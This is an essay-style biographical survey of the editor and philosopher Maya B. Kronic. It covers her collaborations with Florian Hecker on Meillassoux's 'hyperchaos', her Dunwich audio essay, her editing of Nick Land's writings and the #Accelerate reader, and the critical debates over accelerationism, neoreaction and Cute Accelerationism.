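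*The Number and the Siren* is awkward to translate because its evidence is a count of French words. An English version of the poem would prove nothing about Mallarmé, even if it had exactly 707 words. The Sequence Press edition includes the poem in French and in a new translation, and its contents list shows an appendix for the count and a translator's note. Public Seminar calls the book "elegantly translated", and The New Inquiry describes the English poem as "fresh". Reviewers wrote far more about the philosophers than about the quality of Kronic's English.

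Alliez, the fourth of her main authors, writes about painting. In *The Brain-Eye* he follows painters from Delacroix to Cézanne, at a time when Goethe and later physiologists had shown that colour depends partly on the viewer's body. He treats these painters as experimenting on perception rather than recording what they saw. *Undoing the Image* continues with Matisse and Duchamp, who in his view broke with the picture altogether. Kronic had argued something similar about jungle music in the 1990s, when she cared more about what a track did to a dancer than what it signified.

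### Florian Hecker and hyperchaos

Florian Hecker, a German composer of electronic music, contacted Kronic about "Dark Energy", his response to the Trotta interview. According to her Seville talk, the Sadie Coles gallery in London eventually showed it. She then worked with Hecker and the musician Russell Haswell on a piece for Collapse III about their use of UPIC, a system devised by the composer Iannis Xenakis that turns drawings into sound.

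Urbanomic then commissioned a work from Hecker on Meillassoux's concept of "hyperchaos", with money from the Elephant Trust. In Seville, Kronic said that Hecker had become interested in Meillassoux. She was being modest, because Hecker recalls that she pointed him to Meillassoux's book *After Finitude* in Hecker, Meillassoux and Mackay (2015), *Speculative Solution*, the transcript of a conversation at Meillassoux's home in Paris on 22 July 2010.

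Hyperchaos is Meillassoux's name for the kind of time he had described in Collapse II, in which even natural laws can change. He tells Hecker that it could produce a perfectly stable world, or a frozen one in which nothing happens, as easily as extreme disorder. Hyperchaos also differs from randomness. Dice obey laws of probability, so a composer who uses chance is still working inside a lawful world.

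This makes it very hard to turn into sound. Kronic points out that using white noise, the obvious choice, would concede the argument to Kant, who held that experience would be impossible if laws could change at any moment. Meillassoux suggests imagining a world that people could live in but scientists could not study. Its inhabitants would treat objects as drivers treat other cars, which mostly behave as expected but occasionally crash. But he also raises an objection from Leibniz, that any sequence, however disordered, follows some law if the law is complicated enough, so a listener can never be sure of having heard a law break.

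So they gave up on illustrating the idea and set out to make what Hecker calls a "toolbox", which included more than sound. Hecker previewed the piece at The Real Thing, Urbanomic's event at Tate Britain on 3 September 2010. Urbanomic's *Speculative Solution* (2011) also lists performances in Glasgow, Chicago and Kassel. The Viennese label Editions Mego released the recording, and Urbanomic's *Let Hyperchaos Reign!* (2011) gives the release date as 23 May 2011.

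Editions Mego's *Speculative Solution* is a box containing a CD, five metal balls about four millimetres across, and a 160-page book in English and French, which Kronic edited and contributed to. Two of the four tracks have the same title and differ in length by two seconds. *Speculative Solution* recommends loudspeakers at high volume and "frequent recitation" of the texts.

The texts turn out to be necessary. Cyclic Defrost's *Florian Hecker* (2011), a review in a music magazine, describes "seemingly random sounds" from a mass of malfunctioning computers, but Meillassoux wanted to get away from randomness. Someone who has read the book may hear the same sounds differently, but much of that difference then comes from the text. This may not be a failure, since Hecker had said from the start that the piece would not represent the concept.

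Kronic and Hecker continued to work together. For a later collection about Hecker's work, Kronic planned to scatter fragments of each essay through the whole volume, so that the contributors would keep interrupting one another. This plan extended the "forced collaboration" of Collapse to individual sentences. Urbanomic published an edition of Hecker's *Resynthesizers* in 2024.

Her other projects with artists were mostly smaller. She sent Jake and Dinos Chapman some of the articles for the horror volume of Collapse, and they responded with new work, published in the volume as "I Can See". John Gerrard, an Irish artist who builds landscapes as real-time computer simulations, showed work at the Tate event and contributed to the cookery volume. He also introduced Kronic to AO&, a Viennese collective that cooks as part of its art, and she launched the volume during the collective's London residency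 in the summer of 2011. *Simulation, Exercise, Operations*, which Urbanomic published in 2015, grew out of a discussion of Gerrard's work. *Robin Mackay*, a biography from the London music venue Cafe OTO, names the electronic musician Mark Fell among her collaborators. The main publication from their collaboration is his book *Structure and Synthesis*, also from Urbanomic, in which he disputes the view that musicians first have an idea and then use technology to carry it out.

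### By the North Sea

Kronic was herself the artist for *By the North Sea*. Dunwich, on the Suffolk coast, was once a prosperous port, but the sea has taken nearly all of it. She and Mark Fisher went there in 2001 to film and record interviews for what they called a hyperstitional documentary. They made one trip and occasionally talked about continuing the project, but never did. Kronic returned to the material in the week after Fisher's death in January 2017. She describes their friendship as distant, with long depressive absences and promises to meet that they kept putting off.

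The result is an audio essay that combines spoken text with field recordings, sound from the old footage, and music. In Mackay and Barton's *Outsights*, Justin Barton, who made an earlier audio essay about the same coast with Fisher, told her that leaving out the pictures meant "abstracting out space in order to get to space." Kronic calls her own piece a "radio play afflicted by ontological rot". Its four stories take place in 1949, 1968, 2001 and 2017. The first two are about Echidna Stillwell, an anthropologist, and Randolph Templeton, a time-travelling professor, both characters from the CCRU's fiction. In the third, Kronic and Fisher visit Dunwich, and in the last she is alone with the recordings. Actors, a diver, a member of staff at the Dunwich museum and the Lovecraft scholar S. T. Joshi supply other voices.

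All the characters are looking for a kind of time in which nothing is entirely over. *Audio essays as multiverse portals*, Azimonti's December 2024 article in CLOT Magazine, describes two other kinds of time in the piece. In attrition, things wear away and nothing new happens, as at Dunwich. In cataclysm, a single event cuts time in two, so that what came before no longer makes sense. Kronic and Fisher had visited Dunwich a few days before the attacks of 11 September. Kronic offers "templexity", a folded time in which people can return to the past and make something new from it. She told Azimonti that this does not cancel the fact of Fisher's death but suspends it for a while, so that she can see how little of him that fact contains.

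This works better as a description of memory than as a theory of time. People do revise what an old event meant. Kronic gives the example of a patient in psychoanalysis who says something unintended and then understands the past differently, but the event itself does not change. Kronic seems to know this, since she calls the piece "definitively unfinished" and admits that she was refusing an ending.

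She first presented it in an online stream on 28 January 2022, and performances in New York, Berlin and London followed that year. Hyperdub's label page, *Robin Mackay* (2024), gives the release date as 13 September 2024, on Flatlines, its imprint for audio essays. The CD came with a 48-page hardback of the text, under the name Mackay. That month Urbanomic also published *Sonic Faction*, a book about audio essays that Kronic edited with Barton and Steve Goodman, who runs Hyperdub.

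The piece drew a small, warm response. The Quietus review *Robin Mackay* calls it "a knot more than a plot" and can't settle on a category for it, or even on whether it has an author. The reviewer thought it tragic without being depressing, and heard jungle and dusty synthesizers always about to fade out. Azimonti warns that it isn't easy listening and can be disorienting at first, but she felt it came together by the end. Kronic told Azimonti that she had made the piece with Fisher rather than about him. Kronic also said it was neither nostalgic nor a work of mourning, though the Quietus reviewer heard mourning in it.

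## Editing and rethinking accelerationism

When Kronic and Ray Brassier published *Fanged Noumena* in March 2011, Nick Land had been out of British philosophy for more than a decade. Some of his work had never appeared in print, and according to the publisher, the pieces from the mid-1990s had long been "the subject of rumour and vague legend". The 670-page collection covers twenty years of his writing, from early essays on Kant, Heidegger and Bataille to late fictions about codes and the occult.

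### The case for reading Land

Kronic and Brassier treat Land as an explorer who brought back fragments. They call these "tools or weapons" (quoted on the blog Zorosko, 2011) and want readers to pick them up and sharpen them. They write that the book will have succeeded if it "infects a new generation". Laruelle treats philosophy similarly.

According to the blurb for Land's book, his work is "perhaps the only rigorous and culturally-engaged escape route" from the malaise of continental philosophy, and universities blocked it. The word "rigorous" is hard to reconcile with the memoir Kronic published a year later, in which Land gives up any regard for accepted method.

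Kronic has also given a plainer reason. *Land Down Under* (Hurst, 2026) quotes her as saying that Land took up biotechnology, radical Islam, the addictive internet and the rise of China when such subjects were "decidedly outré". He did see what was coming, but his explanation of it was much stranger than the list suggests, and many people noticed China's growth without sharing it. In "Machinic Desire", one of the collected essays, he wrote that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence.

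The first printing of Land's book was 1,000 copies, the same as for a volume of *Collapse*. By May 2026 it was in its thirteenth edition, according to Hurst, who says art students keep it on their bedside tables. It is also read in the technology industry. According to The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a well-thumbed copy (a columnist's exaggeration), and the investor Marc Andreessen has named Land among the patron saints of his "techno-optimism". Land denies that his ideas shaped Silicon Valley and thinks Silicon Valley influenced him instead.

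### A lineage from Marx to the manifesto

The theorist Benjamin Noys introduced the word "accelerationism" in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative* as a criticism of thinkers who hoped to get out of capitalism by going further into it. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted the idea for the left in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. Kronic thought the availability of Land's texts had probably encouraged the revival. In 2014 she and the Austrian philosopher Armen Avanessian edited *#Accelerate*, a 536-page reader that Urbanomic published with Merve Verlag in Berlin.

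They start with Marx's "Fragment on Machines", where he suggests that machines built to extract profit could serve other purposes in a different society. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), which comes next, is a satire about a country whose people have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve past them. Thorstein Veblen, writing in 1904, looks to engineers more than workers for social change. The feminist Shulamith Firestone wants to end the separation between scientists, who build new worlds, and artists, who imagine them.

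The tone changes with the French texts of the 1970s, which include work by Deleuze and Guattari and by Jean-François Lyotard. In *Libidinal Economy* (1974), Lyotard claimed that nineteenth-century workers took a kind of pleasure in the exhaustion of factory labour because it freed them from the village and from their own bodies. He later recanted. Land and the CCRU follow, then the manifesto, with replies by the Italian Marxist Antonio Negri and the artist Patricia Reed, and new philosophy by Brassier, Negarestani and others.

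Kronic explained the selection in *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)*, an e-mail interview with Jiménez de Cisneros from the summer of 2014 for the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona. She said her main reason for publishing the book was that there are many accelerationisms, and that each new version takes some features from its forerunners and discards others. She wanted readers to see the disagreements and then ask whether accelerationism could be a coherent position now, and was not asking them to join a movement.

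In *A Marxist heresy?*, a long review in *Radical Philosophy*, Cunningham (2015) sees the lineage mainly as a prehistory for Srnicek and Williams. He has a point, since a line from Marx to their manifesto makes the manifesto look like the heir to a tradition. Noys's *Malign Velocities*, also from 2014, gives a less flattering lineage, with more weight on the Italian Futurists and the Bolsheviks who wanted to run workers like machine parts. The editors left Noys out of the reader, although he had given accelerationism its name.

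### An engine other than capitalism

Left and right accelerationists agree that capitalism has set off enormous changes but disagree about what drives them. In Champagne Blood's *Interview with Nick Srnicek* (2016), Srnicek said that Land in the 1990s wanted to accelerate capital itself, with human consciousness just floating along on top. In an essay reposted by the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017), Land writes that capital "revolutionizes itself more thoroughly" than any revolution from outside could. On this view, capitalism is the acceleration, so an anti-capitalist accelerationism is a contradiction in terms.

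Kronic took the left's side of this argument seriously but did not fully adopt it. She told Jiménez de Cisneros that it is a fallacy to think a technology must always serve capitalism because capitalists produced it. Srnicek and Williams therefore want to "redeploy and reuse" what exists. A logistics network, for example, might move goods according to need instead of profit. She thought retreating to local food and power instead would be worse than ineffective, because on a planet this crowded many people would die. But she added that reuse is more complicated than people appreciate, and that someone has to work out how deeply capitalist relations have shaped each technology.

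She thought motivation was a harder problem. Investors and consumers keep capitalism moving because they want things from it, and Land thinks nothing could replace those desires as a driving force, so the left has to show that something can. Kronic mentioned the open-source movement, whose programmers give their work away, as a sign that people have other motives. The example is reasonable but imperfect, because companies pay for much open-source work. She openly wondered whether left accelerationism was "another species of leftist wishful thinking", weak beside the recklessness of the right.

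Cunningham makes similar criticisms. He likes the idea of reusing technology, but points out that it has little to do with speed, and that "speeding up" differs from "steering". Without the exciting rhetoric, he thinks, the position comes close to the banal advice that people must start from where they are. He also asks who is supposed to do the steering. Srnicek and Williams call for a new Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for humanity, but never say who this would be. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is about as accelerated as capitalism gets, yet Noys observes that Srnicek and Williams cannot bring themselves to endorse it.

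In an interview that predates Cunningham's review, Kronic conceded much of what he says. The manifesto called for alliances among designers, programmers and logistics experts, and she said that if its demands stayed inside universities the whole thing was "null and void". She was disappointed that academics had immediately started pairing "accelerationism" with other fashionable terms. To the charge of recklessness she replied that accelerationists were no more complicit in capitalism's damage than leftists who merely protest and keep their hands clean. That may be true, but it doesn't make the accelerationists' own plans safer.

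She answered another common criticism by saying that none of the writers in the reader want to sharpen capitalism's contradictions until it breaks, and quoted Deleuze and Guattari's remark that nothing ever died of contradictions. This does not address Noys's objection, which is that capitalists constantly run into limits that capitalism itself creates, such as the cost of labour, and grow by breaking through them. On his view, someone who longs to break through capitalism's limits is repeating what capitalists already do. To answer Noys, an accelerationist would have to say which limits are worth keeping.

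In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, a preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, Noys (2025) reports that the left version has largely faded. Far-right attackers who want to speed up racial conflict now use the word, as do "effective accelerationists" in the technology world, who want to develop AI without regulation and borrow some of their ideas from Land. Noys takes this as proof of how strong the right version is. He criticizes the left for swapping a fear of machines for an equally uncritical love of them, not for asking about technology. A movement can also fade because its members get tired or never gain any power, so the left version's decline doesn't settle Kronic's question about another engine, though nobody has produced one.

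### Whose intelligence?

At the end of the CCCB interview, Kronic asked what kind of intelligence accelerationists hope to bring into the present from the future, and gave three possible answers. It could be capital making itself more and more complicated, blindly and with no regard for human beings, which is Land's view. It could come from people reasoning together, as Negarestani argues in "The Labor of the Inhuman", his essay in the reader. Or the future could be a churning mass of possibilities that people can join by dropping their dogmas but can never control for a political programme. For this last answer she had in mind the design strategist Benedict Singleton, who writes about *mêtis*, the Greek word for cunning. A cunning person has no fixed plan and makes use of whatever happens.

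Kronic did not choose between them. She ended by warning that "intelligence is not necessarily 'our' friend", in this wide sense of intelligence, which includes markets as well as minds. She and Amy Ireland returned to the idea in their history of accelerationism, which appeared in Spanish in 2025. Fernández Giordano (2025) reports in *Maximum Overdrive*, the anthology that opens with their essay, that they ask whether we should bear in mind that intelligence is not always our ally. He would rather ask whether it is ours at all. Kronic appears to have published nothing directly on AI risk, current AI systems or effective accelerationism.

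Negarestani still defends collective reasoning, and attacked Land's alternative in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025). He argues that Land treats whatever wins as justified by winning. Negarestani borrows a distinction from the philosophy of biology between traits that survive and traits that survive because they were useful. A useless gene, for example, can spread because it sits next to a useful one on the chromosome. He also argues that prices don't support Land's position, because they reflect who had money and power as well as what people needed.

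Negarestani also draws on Kronic's memoir of Land, which describes him croaking from behind the stage at Virtual Futures 96. Kronic had presented this behaviour as an experiment, but Negarestani takes it as evidence that Land replaced argument with initiation.

Negarestani's argument counts against Land's values but doesn't refute his forecast. If capital really is escaping human control, the lack of a justification won't slow it down. Kronic made a similar point in 2014, saying that Land's view shouldn't be dismissed just because it disappoints people who want to feel like agents of history.

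### Publishing Land

Land's politics had changed a lot by then. In 2012 he published *The Dark Enlightenment*, a long response to the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants to replace elected leaders with monarchs who run the state like chief executives. Land became a leading voice of neoreaction, the movement around these ideas. He has also promoted what he calls "hyper-racism" and "race realism", and Hurst finds antisemitic theories on his X account. Srnicek told Champagne Blood that he stopped reading Land when the racist writing started.

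Kronic thought people should read neoreactionary writing and answer it. She told Jiménez de Cisneros that Land had never pretended to be left-wing, that powerful people were invested in neoreaction, and that its ideas would matter more and more this century. She thought the left offered little in reply except superiority and snide dismissal. Her prediction was good, since Hurst notes that some of neoreaction's adherents went on to hold posts at the highest levels of the Trump governments.

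She also compared neoreaction to a collective fiction, and said that fiction can slip ideas past readers who would otherwise reject them. She meant this as a reason to study how neoreactionaries write, but it is an equally good reason to be careful about circulating their writing.

Shut Down LD50, a group that campaigned against a London gallery, argued against giving Land a platform. In the extract in e-flux Conversations' *Why is Nick Land still embraced*, the group says that his philosophy and politics cannot be separated, because "More Capitalism!" was always the essence of both. That objection would apply to his early essays as much as his late ones. One commenter asked Urbanomic and Sequence Press by name what they had to say about "platforming Mr. Land", and neither answered in the thread. Others replied that refusing to host him would not stop his ideas from spreading, and that his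 opponents should read him as "opposition research".

Kronic's editorial record gives her a partial defence. The writings in *Fanged Noumena* end in 2007, five years before *The Dark Enlightenment*, and she said that none of the neoreactionary material appears explicitly in *#Accelerate*. But she and Avanessian did include "Teleoplexy", a later essay in which, as Cunningham describes it, Land sides with capital accumulation against anything that might compensate for it, above all the state. In that essay, Land's philosophy is close to his politics. Kronic's argument also justifies reading Land better than it justifies publishing him. Neither she nor Urbanomic appears to have answered the objection directly since.

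### Cute Accelerationism

Kronic wrote *Cute Accelerationism* (2024) with Amy Ireland, a theorist, poet and Urbanomic editor. Unsound's *Maya B. Kronic & Amy Ireland* describes Ireland as a key member of Laboria Cuboniks, the feminist collective known for a 2015 manifesto on technology and alienation.

Ireland told Iadarola that around 2017 the online factions of accelerationism were competing to be the darkest, each claiming to face a reality that the others couldn't handle. She and Kronic thought all the factions were looking in the wrong place. Kronic likes the answer that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, gave in 2014 when asked what he had never expected people to do with the internet: "Kittens." The Warwick writers had expected the future to look like *The Terminator*, but it brought cat pictures, nail art, boys in miniskirts and people having surgery to look like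 dolls.

Ireland describes this as a feedback loop in which people see flat, filtered images, change their bodies to match, and circulate new images. Kronic adds that cuteness is always "too cute", so it has no natural stopping point. It therefore fits the accelerationists' old model of a change that feeds on itself, without the morbid imagery. She heard the same thing in the music of the producer SOPHIE and the label PC Music, which used high voices and bouncing, rubbery sounds to do what jungle producers had once done with drum breaks.

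Kronic and Ireland have good evidence about how people online are changing themselves, but this doesn't rule out hostile machines like the Terminator, which could easily exist alongside cute pictures.

In the book, Kronic and Ireland reduce accelerationism to a slogan, which is to "submit to the future" early enough to help make it "too late to turn back". Kronic says that this takes determined effort as well as passivity, and compares it to falling in love. Nobody decides to fall in love, but a person can give in to it or hold back, and someone who gives in will soon have a life she can't easily undo. The idea is related to hyperstition, because the future comes about partly through people's commitment to it. They were writing from experience. Ireland recalls that Kronic was living in a field and she herself in a tent, with no money, before the pandemic left them on opposite sides of the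 world.

Kronic's transition belongs to the same process. She describes it as "a strange, disconcerting ordeal" that also held a great deal of joy, and she wanted to see what would happen if she took euphoria as the starting point. She treats transition as a process undergone through the senses, in which small changes in how the body feels can lead to very large ones. On this account, she had to be willing to put her identity at risk but didn't need to know in advance who she would become.

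This makes *Cute Accelerationism* the closest of her books to the third answer from 2014, a future that people can join but not control. It also gives her something Land lacked, a way for a person who starts from joy to tell whether the change is good for her. It's less clear how this would work for a whole society, because a person in love submits only on her own behalf, while technological change also affects people who never welcomed it. Xenogothic's *Cute/Acc’s Postmodern Princedoms* (2024), a blogger's response to the book, raises the hopeful possibility that people could affirm the way capitalism unsettles their identities, which a melancholy left sees only as an obstacle.

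Negarestani values the book as a record of "conceptual self-experimentation" but worries about readers who take up cuteness as if it had no history. Japanese cute culture developed after a war whose crimes the country never fully accounted for. Members of Unit 731, who had experimented on prisoners, escaped prosecution by giving the Americans their data, and the Japanese state later used cuteness to improve its image abroad. For Negarestani, the kitten is a plush version of the wolf, harder to accuse when it bites. The title of Kronic and Ireland's chapter "One or Several Catboys?", listed on Kronic's website in a 2025 Ukrainian translation, plays on Deleuze and Guattari's "One or Several Wolves?"
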